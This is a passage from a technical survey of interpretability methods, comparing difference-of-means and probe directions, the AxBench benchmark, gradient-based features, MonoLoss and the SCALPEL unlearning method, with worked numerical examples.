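Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first averages 2 higher in texts about chess than in other texts. A text's formality, which is unrelated to chess, adds the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 1, to both coordinates. Each coordinate also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

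The difference of means is $(2, 0)$, so it points along the first axis, and responses along it vary with formality. The second coordinate contains no information about chess, but it does measure formality. Subtracting it from the first coordinate therefore cancels most of the unwanted variation, and this is what the logistic probe learns to do. If the variation follows the same bell curve in both groups, the probe's direction is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix within each group:

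$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 1 \\ 1 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The table gives all three directions at length 1, with the threshold halfway between the groups.

| | Direction | Angle from first axis | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0° | 81% | 19% |
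| Soft score, $\tau = 0.5$, $\lambda = 1$ | (0.88, −0.47) | −28° | 91% | 9% |
| Logistic probe | (0.78, −0.62) | −39° | 93% | 7% |

The soft-score direction lies in between because a gradual gate has much the same effect as extra noise in every direction, with a standard deviation of about $1.7\tau$. With $\lambda = 1$, the best direction is roughly

$$\big(\Sigma + (1.7\tau)^2 I\big)^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

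where $I$ is the identity matrix. At $\tau = 0.1$ it is within a degree or so of the logistic probe, and at $\tau = 2$ it is about 6 degrees from the difference of means. On real data, the soft-score direction and the probe may differ even at low temperatures, because the logistic loss gives weight to outliers that the soft score ignores.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) analyses the same tilt in logistic regression. If two weight vectors give the same average responses, the one whose responses vary less fits the labels better. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) looks for the direction that represents whether a statement is true, and treats the tilt as a weakness of logistic probes for that purpose.

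The difference of means can also tilt towards another property if the positives and negatives differ in it on average. Suppose the chess texts in the sample have an average formality of 0.5 and the other texts have an average of −0.5. The difference of means becomes $(3, 1)$, which tilts 18 degrees towards formality. The logistic probe still tilts the other way, at −32 degrees. Choosing negatives that are as formal as the positives would solve the problem.

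*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) states this condition explicitly. Following Haufe and colleagues, it distinguishes a pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, from a filter, the direction from which the concept is easiest to read. The difference of means is a pattern, provided that other properties vary independently of the concept, and a probe's weight vector is a filter. The paper links the two with a one-parameter family of directions. On Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs in which species and background are correlated, its results improved steadily as the direction moved closer to the pattern.

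In real networks, a pattern and its filter can differ greatly. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares them for 150 probes in two language models, using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A probe's weights are the filter, and multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the activations gives the pattern. The patterns had a median cosine of 0.99 with the difference of means, but only 0.30 and 0.23 with the weights in the two models. The weights were also less stable than the difference of means. Among five versions of a probe trained on overlapping parts of the data, the two least similar had a median cosine of 0.82 and 0.84 in the two models, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means.

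*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports much closer agreement between the probe and the difference of means, with average cosines of 0.98 and 0.99 for compassion, and 0.94 and 0.80 for honesty. It attributes the lowest figure to greater overlap between positives and negatives. In the chess example, overlap alone would not make the two directions differ, since they would coincide if the noise were equal in every direction. The strength of regularisation may also explain part of the difference between the two papers, because a strong penalty on the size of the weights brings the probe closer to the difference of means.

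### Learning both directions without labels

In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) look for a concept's encoding and decoding directions at once in image networks. The encoding direction writes the concept into the activations, and the decoding direction reads it from them.

A version of the chess example without noise shows how the two are related. If $a_1$ is the amount of chess and $a_2$ the amount of formality, the activation is

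$$h = a_1 (1, 0) + a_2 (1, 1).$$

Chess has the encoding direction $(1,0)$, but projecting $h$ onto it gives $a_1 + a_2$. Projecting $h$ onto the decoding direction $(1,-1)$ gives $a_1$. This decoding direction depends on how the network encodes formality as well as chess. If formality had the encoding direction $(0,1)$, then $(1,0)$ would be both the encoding and the decoding direction for chess.

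Doumanoglou and his coauthors learn a set of decoding directions without concept labels. Each direction has its own threshold, so every image patch gets a soft yes or no for every concept. The method favours solutions in which each patch has only a few concepts. A second step estimates the matching encoding directions from the activations.

The method also uses the network's weights, by aligning the region where the concept detectors are undecided with the region where the network's predictions are uncertain. This is meant to favour concepts that influence the predictions. The method improved on an earlier technique for the same purpose in three of four comparisons, by up to 22.6% on measures of interpretability. Doumanoglou and colleagues report that it recovers the correct pairs on artificial data with known directions.

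### AxBench

The distinction between reading and writing matters in practice because people want directions both for detecting concepts and for steering models. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on both tasks, using 500 concepts taken from the labels of Gemma Scope latents. The training set for each concept has 72 positives, written by GPT-4o mini to express the concept, and 72 negatives, which are Gemma's ordinary answers to other instructions. The test set adds near misses, such as texts that use a related word in another sense.

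To steer the model, they added a multiple of the direction to its activations while it answered an instruction. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0. They chose the steering strength on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models.

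| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Latent with the best AUC on the training set | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word-count classifier | 0.914 | not tested |
| Latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The difference of means and the logistic probe detect the concept equally well, but the probe steers less than half as well, as expected of a filter. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction for both detection and steering. It adds the direction to the activations in proportion to how strongly they already respond to it, and adjusts the direction until the model assigns a high probability to the positive texts. This direction steered better than the others, but much less well than asking for the concept in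 the prompt.

The detection scores are less impressive than they look. A classifier that only counts words reached 0.914, so most of the generated texts can be classified by vocabulary alone. GPT-4o mini wrote the positives and Gemma the training negatives, so a learned direction could also separate the two models' styles. The methods' ranking changed little when Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives, which reduced the share of positives to about 1%.

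Choosing an autoencoder latent by its AUC instead of its label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the poor result for autoencoders came from their labels. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) later searched another kind of dictionary, also built without labels, and reached 0.937 at one of the four layers. The difference of means scored 0.946 at that layer, so for detection, learning a direction had only a small advantage over a good search.

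Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench also underestimated autoencoders for steering. They matched Gemma Scope latents with the tags of posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They scored each match by F1, calculated as if every tag occurred in one post out of a thousand, so that common and rare tags were comparable. On several sites, the best matches steered about as well as LoRA, a light form of finetuning, had in AxBench. But they kept at most 50 pairs of latent and tag per site, so they tested only concepts for which the autoencoder had a good latent. AxBench tested every method on the same 500 concepts.

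The reverse gap also occurs, where something trained to steer is a poor detector. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) trained two kinds of small add-on for a Gemma model on AxBench concepts. The add-ons scored 0.867 and 0.914 on steering in a modified version of the test, but their detection AUCs were only 0.571 and 0.686.

### Targeted features from activations and gradients

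*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* studies this gap with ten language models and 15 tasks. It calls a feature "targeted" if researchers build it for a concept they chose beforehand. Each training example has a context, its real continuation (such as "she") and an alternative continuation (such as "he").

Contrasts can be pairwise or one-sided. A pairwise contrast uses examples from two classes and yields an axis from one to the other, such as from Christian to Muslim. A one-sided contrast compares real examples of one class with alternatives from outside it, so the feature measures the presence of that class. Ten classes give 45 pairwise features but only ten one-sided ones. On tasks that allow both, one-sided features mostly did as well as pairwise ones.

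The researchers compared three sources for building a feature: the activations, the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the activations, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. They built a feature from each source in two ways, by averaging the differences between real and alternative continuations or by training a small encoder and decoder. Averaging the activation differences gives the familiar difference of means.

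The detection score is the lowest of several measures, including the AUC against neutral text and against the most easily confused other class. A feature for Christianity that also responds to Islam would therefore score low. The intervention score is the average change in the target word's probability when one pushes the model towards and away from that word. The pushes were not allowed to noticeably damage the model's general predictions.

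Averaged activations gave the best detection, while gradients gave the strongest interventions. For religion in GPT-2, the difference of means scored 96.5 out of 100 on detection and changed the target's probability by 7.9 percentage points. Averaged weight gradients scored 89.4 on detection but changed the probability by 15.1 points. Overall, averaged activation gradients, which require no change to the weights, had about twice the effect of averaged activations, but most of this advantage depended on choosing a good layer.

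A likely reason is that a gradient measures how the output would respond to a change, while an activation only shows what is present. Position also matters, because the activations for "he" and "she" differ only once the word is in the text, but an intervention has to act before the model produces the word. When the researchers tested the effect of position with autoencoder latents, selecting latents at the earlier position raised their average effect from 5.0 to 7.5 points, still far below that of gradients.

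In a smaller comparison, logistic probes detected concepts slightly better than the difference of means, but intervening with them often had almost no effect. For religion in GPT-2, the probe had a perfect detection score but changed the probability by only 1.7 points. For countries in Mistral-7B, however, the probe had an effect of 43 points and the difference of means only 20, so a filter is not always a bad direction for steering.

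### When one direction is not enough

Some concepts have no single direction that separates them from everything else. Suppose examples of a concept have a response of 0 along some line, and other examples have a response of −1 or 1. No single cutoff on that line separates the two groups, but two neurons can if one fires above −0.5 and the other fires below 0.5, because only examples of the concept make both fire.

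*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* turns this into exact conditions for ReLU autoencoders. They use the convex hull of a set of points, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Write $C$ for the activations of inputs with the concept and $D$ for those of all other inputs. One neuron can separate the two if and only if

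$$\text{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\text{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing,$$

where the bar adds the boundary points of a set. The two hulls must not meet, because a neuron fires on one side of a flat boundary. Several neurons that must all fire together can separate $C$ if and only if

$$\text{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{D} = \varnothing.$$

This is a weaker condition. Negatives may now surround the concept, because different neurons can exclude them on different sides. But no combination of this kind can exclude a negative in the middle of the positives without also excluding some positives.

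The conditions must hold for all inputs, not only a sample. A small sample in a space of many dimensions nearly always meets the first condition, so perfect separation of the training examples is weak evidence that the condition holds for all inputs. Meeting the conditions means only that suitable neurons could exist, not that training will find them.

The paper tests trained autoencoders on ten image classes and five star-rating classes of sentences from Yelp reviews. For each concept, it ranks the neurons by F1 and requires the top few to fire together. With ReLU autoencoders, 13 of the 15 concepts got their best F1 from several neurons. For tench, a kind of fish, five neurons raised F1 from 0.446 to 0.768 in one autoencoder. These neurons came from an existing dictionary, and a newly fitted direction might have done better, so the result doesn't show that the 13 concepts are impossible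 to separate with one direction. Across all the autoencoders, 12 of the 15 concepts got their best score from a single neuron of a Top-K autoencoder, in which only the $k$ most active neurons fire. Whether such a neuron fires depends on the other neurons' activations, so its firing region can have a more complicated shape than a ReLU neuron's.

*MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for concepts with more than two values, similarly extends the difference of means. It computes the difference between the averages of each pair of classes and keeps the few directions that account for most of these differences.

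### Finding concepts from a model's behaviour

All the labelled methods above require someone to name the concept first. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, replace concept labels with classes of behaviour. In their main example, a model judges whether the person in a short biography earns a six-figure salary. The answer is usually yes for high-income occupations and no for low-income ones, but for medium-income occupations it depends on gender. This gives four classes of behaviour, which the method uses to try to recover occupation and gender from the activations without labels for either.

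The method compresses an activation into a few numbers $z$, one per concept, and trains them to predict the class of behaviour. This is not enough to identify the concepts, because any mixture of occupation and gender could predict equally well. The contrastive part therefore adds a constraint. For two classes $k$ and $l$, the method learns a shift $\delta_{kl}$ in which only one entry is not zero, and minimises

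$$\min_{i,j}\, \big\lVert z_j^{(l)} - z_i^{(k)} - \delta_{kl} \big\rVert^2,$$

where $i$ and $j$ run over sampled examples of the two classes. Some example of one class must therefore turn into an example of the other when a single number changes. The shifts together must cover every entry of $z$. If every concept really is the only thing that has to change between some pair of classes, and behaviour depends on the concepts in a simple log-linear way, Goyal and colleagues prove that the method recovers the concepts up to their order and scale.

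The method was tested on real biographies with simulated behaviour. The disentanglement score is 1 if each learned number captures at most one concept. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the score was 0.86. Without the contrastive constraint it was 0.05, although the learned numbers still contained most of the information. Even with help from the true labels, the best pair of autoencoder latents reached only 0.76.

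The researchers designed the behaviour in these results to satisfy their assumption. In a second study, they used Llama's real refusals of harmful requests and found two separate axes, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic. They had no correct answer to compare these axes with, and they acknowledge that the assumption is hard to verify.

### Does the model use the direction?

The main objection to learned directions is that optimisation can build a detector that the model does not use. For example, a network may contain information about a photograph's brightness simply because brightness affects its early layers. A probe can combine many coordinates into an excellent brightness detector even if no later layer combines them that way.

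Training on random labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, shows how much of a probe's success comes from its flexibility, but not whether the model uses what the probe finds. To find that out, researchers have to change the activations and observe the output. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* did this for 200 questions that compare magnitudes, moving activations along the fitted direction at four strengths and at several layers, and also along ten random directions, since any sufficiently large change might affect the answers.

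Such tests can distinguish directions with equal detection scores. *The Geometry of Truth* found that the difference-of-means direction classified statements about as accurately as logistic probes but had more influence on the model's output.

Another reply is to build the model's behaviour into the training, as ReFT-r1, gradient-based features and the alignment step of Doumanoglou and colleagues do. One can also limit the search to existing latents. When Jørgensen and Hansen left out the step that selected latents for their effect on the output, steering got only slightly worse. This suggests that latents that match a tag well often influence the output too, at least for the fairly common topics Jørgensen and Hansen tested.

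A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one. In the chess example, a later neuron might subtract the second coordinate from the first, just as the logistic probe does. The model would then use the probe's direction to detect chess, even though chess never moves the activations along that direction.

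## Training networks and autoencoders towards specific features

Fitting a direction to a finished network leaves the network as it is. Researchers can also change the features themselves, by adding a specificity score to the loss that trains them:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \alpha S.$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss, such as a classifier's error or an autoencoder's reconstruction error, $S$ is a differentiable score averaged over many features, and $\alpha$ sets the score's weight. Features may then become specific while the network learns. But the network may also perform worse on its task, or training may raise $S$ in ways that have little to do with specificity.

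### Training for and against class selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tried this on image classifiers. Their score was the class selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues, which compares a unit's response to its top class with its response to the rest. They averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, leaving out the output layer because its units have to be selective for the network to classify anything. A positive $\alpha$ trains for selectivity and a negative one trains against it. They repeated each setting 20 times with different random seeds.

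Training against selectivity did surprisingly little harm to accuracy. ResNet18, trained on a collection of small photographs called Tiny ImageNet, had an average selectivity index of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6% without the extra term. With $\alpha = -1$, the index fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With $\alpha = -3$, the index fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. A smaller network, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell almost to zero.

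Training for selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest weight tested, and ResNet18 fell to about 25% at $\alpha = 5$.

Leavitt and Morcos checked two ways the results could mislead. A network penalised for selective units could keep its selectivity in directions that combine several units, so they searched each network for the direction with the highest class selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers. When training instead rewarded selectivity, a unit could get a high index by staying silent on nearly every input, but most units still fired on at least 80% of inputs at $\alpha = 0.7$, where accuracy had already dropped.

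The experiment is good evidence about class selectivity, which is a narrow kind of specificity. A unit that responds only to fur is specific to one concept, but its class selectivity index is modest because many classes of animal have fur. Rewarding a high index pushes such a unit to respond to a single animal instead, even though other units may depend on its response to fur. Applying the term only to the first three layers gave similar results to applying it only to the last three, although one might expect this problem to matter mostly in early layers.

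Later work with the same loss term suggests that class selectivity is not always harmful. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* found that less selective networks coped better with noise, blur and similar damage to images, but worse with adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool the network.

### A score that needs no labels

Labels cover only a small part of what a network might represent. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025) proposes a score that doesn't need labels, usually called MonoScore, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another.

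A separate image encoder turns each image $n$ into a vector $h_n$ of length 1, so that $h_n \cdot h_m$ measures the similarity of two images. The latent's activations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1; call the results $\tilde a_n$. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of images, with each pair weighted by the product of its two activations:

$$\text{MonoScore} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m \,(h_n \cdot h_m)}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}.$$

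Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 on two cat photographs, 0.5 on a photograph of a car, and 0 on everything else. The cat photographs have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.1 to the car photograph. The pair of cats has weight 1 and the two mixed pairs have weight 0.5 each, so the score is $(0.8 + 0.05 + 0.05)/2 = 0.45$, whereas it would be 0.8 without the car.

(The formula that Pach and colleagues print divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. A latent that fires at full strength on 1% of images could then score at most about 0.0001, whereas they report scores of up to 1.00, so they presumably computed the weighted average. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) also describes the score that way.)

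To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people two grids of images, each containing the 16 images that most strongly activated one neuron, and asked which grid looked more focused on the same thing. They collected three answers to each of 1,000 questions. The majority answer matched the score 79% of the time, assuming that differences in score are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. Agreement was 94% for the largest differences and 56% for differences below 0.1, which is little better than guessing. People saw only the strongest images, so the study doesn't test how well the score accounts for weaker activations.

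Unlike a contrastive score, MonoScore uses no named concept, positives or negatives. This makes it easy to apply to thousands of latents at once, but it does not reward coverage. A latent that fires on two nearly identical photographs of one cat gets a score close to 1, however many other cats it misses. MonoScore also relies on the encoder's measure of visual similarity to determine whether images share a concept. A latent that responded to every kind of musical instrument and nothing else would probably score lower than one that responded only to grand pianos, although each is specific to its own concept.

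### MonoLoss

Computing MonoScore from its definition means comparing every pair of images, which is too slow to repeat at each training step. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, remove the pairs with an old algebraic trick. Squaring the sum $\sum_n \tilde a_n h_n$ produces every pair twice, plus each image paired with itself. Since $h_n \cdot h_n = 1$, those self-pairs add up to $\sum_n \tilde a_n^2$, and subtracting them leaves twice the numerator. The same works for the denominator, so

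$$\text{MonoScore} = \frac{\big\lVert \sum_n \tilde a_n h_n \big\rVert^2 - \sum_n \tilde a_n^2}{\big(\sum_n \tilde a_n\big)^2 - \sum_n \tilde a_n^2}.$$

In the cat example, this gives $(4.05 - 2.25)/(6.25 - 2.25) = 0.45$, as before. The result is exact, and computing the sums takes only one pass through the images. For 65,536 images, the computation time fell from 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds.

The training term, MonoLoss, is 1 minus the average MonoScore of all latents that fire in the current batch. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues add it, with a small weight, to an autoencoder's ordinary loss. They tested it on four types of autoencoder, three image encoders and two image collections, and MonoScore rose in 23 of the 24 combinations. One combination was a BatchTopK autoencoder, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch, trained on CLIP activations from Open Images. Its MonoScore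 rose from 0.361 to 0.514, while the share of variance it reconstructs ($R^2$) barely changed, from 0.786 to 0.781.

They also measured purity on ImageNet. A latent's purity is the share of the images activating it that belong to the most common class among them, which is the latent's precision for that class. The table gives their ImageNet results for BatchTopK autoencoders with and without MonoLoss.

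| Encoder | $R^2$ | MonoScore | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.846 → 0.840 | 0.437 → 0.602 | 0.144 → 0.462 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.846 → 0.848 | 0.466 → 0.583 | 0.233 → 0.326 |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 0.787 → 0.763 | 0.245 → 0.646 | 0.152 → 0.723 |

The purity gains are the more convincing evidence because the loss doesn't use class labels. The gain is largest for the encoder trained with labels, perhaps because its activations already separate classes well and the autoencoder only had to stop mixing them.

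The example images in the paper are consistent with the numbers. The images that activate one latent most strongly show polar bears and ice, with or without MonoLoss. The images that activate it more weakly include sports and food when the model is trained without MonoLoss, but are mostly bears when it is trained with it.

However, purity, like MonoScore, does not measure how much of a class a latent misses. A latent that fires on a single image has a purity of 1, so both scores would rise if latents simply fired on fewer images.

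### Training a latent for a named concept

When researchers know the concept in advance, they can reserve one latent for it and add that latent's soft score to the autoencoder's loss. This term could counteract feature absorption. In the earlier example of the token "short", the autoencoder lowers its sparsity penalty by $0.59\beta$ if the latent for "starts with S" stays off and the latent for "short" represents both features. A label term that adds more than $0.59\beta$ to the loss for each missed positive removes that incentive. For language models, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues mention one earlier loss meant to encourage monosemanticity, the "condition loss" in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* by Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025).

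In *Neuralyzing the Trace*, Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) aim to make a language model stop using what it learned about one person without losing anything else, which is a form of unlearning. Their method, SCALPEL, trains an autoencoder to have latents for that person, then subtracts those latents' contributions from the model's activations. They test it on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors.

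They argue that ordinary autoencoders are bad at finding such narrow concepts because the reconstruction error favours whatever varies most. Suppose an activation is a sum of uncorrelated parts, one per concept, and the errors in reconstructing the parts are uncorrelated too. If $E_j$ is the average squared length of part $j$ and $C_j$ is the fraction of it that the autoencoder captures, the reconstruction error is

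$$\sum_j E_j (1 - C_j).$$

If a broad concept such as the question-and-answer format has $E = 100$ and one author has $E = 1$, capturing another 1% of the format reduces the error as much as capturing everything about the author. Zehavi and colleagues tried to measure this gap in a small Qwen model. They took the three directions along which ordinary activations vary most, removed them from the activations for the authors the model was meant to forget, and found the three main directions in what remained. The first three had 329 times as much variance as the second three. Part of this gap is built in, because the method removes the largest directions before measuring the rest. However, they report that a random split of the same data gives a much smaller gap, which makes the figure more meaningful.

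### The InfoNCE term in SCALPEL

SCALPEL addresses this problem by borrowing InfoNCE, a loss from contrastive representation learning, so both senses of "contrastive" apply here. This is the loss given earlier for pairs of altered photographs, but SCALPEL uses a version with several positives and compares tokens instead of photographs.

Each token $i$ has a code, which lists the activations of all latents, each multiplied by the length of the latent's dictionary direction. The similarity $\text{sim}(i,j)$ is the cosine between two codes. The positives $P(i)$ are other tokens from texts about the same author, and the negatives $N(i)$ come from texts about authors the model should remember, or from Wikipedia-style text. The loss for token $i$ is

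$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{A^+}{A^+ + A^-}, \qquad A^+ = \sum_{j \in P(i)} e^{\text{sim}(i,j)/\tau}, \qquad A^- = \sum_{j \in N(i)} e^{\text{sim}(i,j)/\tau}.$$

With one positive, ten negatives and $\tau = 0.5$, the loss is $\ln 11 \approx 2.40$ if all the codes are identical. If the positive has the same code as token $i$ and the negatives share no active latent with it, the loss is $\ln(1 + 10e^{-2}) \approx 0.86$.

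Zehavi and colleagues chose their examples sensibly. To get varied positives, they rewrote the texts about each author with 16 templates and translated them into other languages and back, while keeping names, dates and titles fixed. A latent that responds to a particular wording won't activate on many of these versions. The texts about the remembered authors are near misses, since they have the same style and format.

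SCALPEL divides its latent code into two blocks, one for structure that many texts share and one for what distinguishes the target from the background. Only latents in the second block are candidates for removal.

### What the geometric argument proves

Zehavi and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when all tokens about an author have the same code, up to scale, and share no active latent with the negatives. Latent activations are never negative, so the cosine between two codes lies between 0 and 1, and the loss is smallest when every positive has a cosine of 1 and every negative a cosine of 0. For nearly optimal codes, they prove that if $A^-/A^+$ is at most $1 + \delta$ times its smallest possible value, then the average similarity to the negatives is at most $\tau\delta$, and the positives must also be similar on average.

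At the optimum, then, every latent that fires on the author fires on all the author's tokens and on none of the negatives, which gives perfect sensitivity and a false-positive rate of zero on the training examples. But the proof doesn't show that training reaches this optimum, which may well be incompatible with good reconstruction. A biography of an invented author contains common words such as "the" and "born", and an autoencoder that gave these words entirely different latents in every biography would need a very large dictionary. Zehavi and colleagues therefore limit the result to cases where the optimal codes are compatible with reconstruction.

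The result also doesn't separate the targets from one another. The loss never uses one author to be forgotten as a negative for another, so a latent that fires on all of them could be optimal. Some of the trained latents are in fact shared by several authors. This is harmless if the aim is to forget the whole group, but these latents are not specific to one person.

The trained codes fall well short of the optimum. On new activations from the Qwen model, the average similarity between tokens about one author exceeded their similarity to the background by 0.43, where a perfect result would be 1. The difference was 0.27 for a single-block autoencoder with the contrastive term and about −0.01 for an ordinary autoencoder. So the contrastive term helps, and separating the two blocks helps further.

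To choose latents for removal, SCALPEL divides each latent's average activation on the author by its average on the background. A second proof uses this ratio to bound the average change to background activations. If every chosen latent is at least 20 times as active on the author as on the background, that change is at most a twentieth of the latents' total average activation on the author, times the strength of the intervention. This follows almost directly from the definition of the ratio. The proof does not bound the worst-case change or the effect on the model's answers.

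In unlearning experiments on small models from three families, removing SCALPEL's latents made the models forget with much less damage than removing an ordinary autoencoder's latents. The results were competitive with those of methods that change the model's weights. However, the knowledge stays in the weights, because SCALPEL only filters the activations.

### Do specific units help or hurt a network?

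An autoencoder runs alongside a network, so making its latents more specific can at worst make its reconstructions less accurate. Making the network's own units more specific could change the network's performance, and researchers disagree about whether the change would be for better or worse.

Wang and colleagues argue in *Learning from Emergence* that monosemantic neurons hurt performance. They suggest that large models perform well partly because a smaller share of their neurons is monosemantic, and propose a way to suppress such neurons during training. Yan, Xiang and colleagues reply in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* that this conclusion does not hold for other models. In preference alignment, where a language model learns from people's choices between answers, they find that monosemanticity rises with performance. They recommend a training term that makes features less correlated,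 and report that it improves alignment.

The two sides may not be measuring the same thing. Wang and colleagues score a neuron by how far a response lies from the neuron's average, which requires no concepts. Yan, Xiang and colleagues use low correlation between features as a proxy for monosemanticity, but uncorrelated features can still be polysemantic. For example, a neuron that responds to cats and cars may be uncorrelated with one that responds to Korean text and HTTP requests. Decorrelation could therefore help by reducing redundancy between neurons without making any neuron more specific.

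Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues offer some evidence that specificity helps. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 and a CLIP model on three image collections, using MonoLoss with four different weights. The best results beat ordinary fine-tuning in all six combinations of model and collection. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 80.34% to 80.93%.

This result looks weaker on a closer reading. The gain on ImageNet appeared only at the largest weight, and the other three weights gave slightly lower accuracy than training without MonoLoss. Of the 24 runs with MonoLoss, 17 beat the baseline, most by less than 0.3 points. An accuracy of 88% on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100 has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so many of these differences could be due to chance. Choosing the best of four weights also favours MonoLoss. The term acted only on one extra layer just before the output, where units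 that resemble class detectors are least likely to reduce accuracy.

Leavitt and Morcos still have the strongest result in the dispute, with 20 repetitions per setting and a large effect. They show that one can't simply force units to respond to single classes. None of these experiments settles whether units that each respond to one edge, texture or grammatical role would help or hurt.

### Raising the score more than the property

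A score that tracks specificity in ordinary networks may stop doing so once networks are trained to increase it, because gradient descent can raise the score in ways the score's designers didn't anticipate.

MonoLoss shows several signs of this. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues first applied it directly to the last layer of a classifier, the network overfitted to a fixed subset of images that kept the score high, so they added the extra layer. In autoencoders, latents that don't fire in a batch are left out of the average, so the average rises if a low-scoring latent stops firing. Training can't target this directly, but reducing a latent's activations on dissimilar images may eventually stop it from firing. With the SigLIP2 encoder and the strongest weight they tried, nearly 40% of latents had a score of zero. That weight was 3.5 times the one used for their main Open Images results with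 this encoder.

Latents can also become too narrow. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues compared the neurons that ranked eleventh by MonoScore in ResNet-50 when it was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with and without MonoLoss. Without MonoLoss, the neuron fired on 2,837 images, including frogs, ships and aeroplanes. With it, the neuron fired on only 73, and the examples shown are all horses. They present this as evidence of selectivity, and the neuron's precision may be excellent, but the CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 horses, so its sensitivity as a horse detector is at most about 7%.

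A higher MonoScore doesn't always mean higher purity. On ImageNet with CLIP, an autoencoder with a plain ReLU and an L1 penalty had a MonoScore of 0.456 without MonoLoss, slightly above the BatchTopK autoencoder's 0.437, but its purity was 0.002, compared with 0.144 for BatchTopK. MonoLoss raised the ReLU autoencoder's MonoScore to 0.550, but its purity only to 0.007. A likely reason is that image encoders assign fairly high similarity even to unrelated images. In the fine-tuned CLIP model, a neuron that fired on a mixture of dogs, aeroplanes and horses scored 0.806, compared with 0.881 for one whose images were frogs. Reporting the MonoScore of a random set of images would help, since 0 is clearly not the right baseline.

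The selectivity ratio in SCALPEL also rose more than the practical benefit did. For the Qwen model, the average ratio of the five best latents per author was 1.9 for an ordinary autoencoder, 4.0 for the single-block contrastive one and 24.5 for SCALPEL. While tuning the methods, Zehavi and colleagues measured how much more probability the model gave to correct answers it should keep than to those it should forget. The best margins were 0.073, 0.528 and 0.526 respectively. The first rise in selectivity came with a much larger margin, but the second, sixfold rise came with no further improvement. These are tuning results, and in the final benchmark SCALPEL was on or near the best trade-off between forgetting and remembering. Still, a ratio can grow very large just because its denominator approaches zero, and at some point the latents' remaining activity on the background is too weak to matter.

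Indirect targets have a similar weakness. Researchers who train autoencoders often track reconstruction error, sparsity and the share of latents that never fire, hoping that good values mean monosemantic latents. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) combines these three metrics and compares the result with a direct measure of monosemanticity. The rank correlation is 0.71 for the range of strongest activations but only 0.36 overall. An autoencoder that scores well on these metrics may therefore have latents that respond to several concepts at weaker activations, even if their top examples all show one.

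A partial safeguard is to evaluate the trained features with a measure that training didn't optimise. Leavitt and Morcos, for example, confirmed their effect with a second selectivity measure that isn't differentiable. For MonoLoss, one could at least compute the final score with a different image encoder. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) avoids the image encoder by treating two images as similar if many of the same latents fire on both, although this makes the score depend on the autoencoder under test. Neither change would reveal missed positives, because finding them requires labels for at least some concepts. A soft score with $\lambda = 1$ can build this check into training, because a feature that doesn't fire on its positives loses as much as it could gain by not firing on any negative.

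## Testing the scores against other evidence

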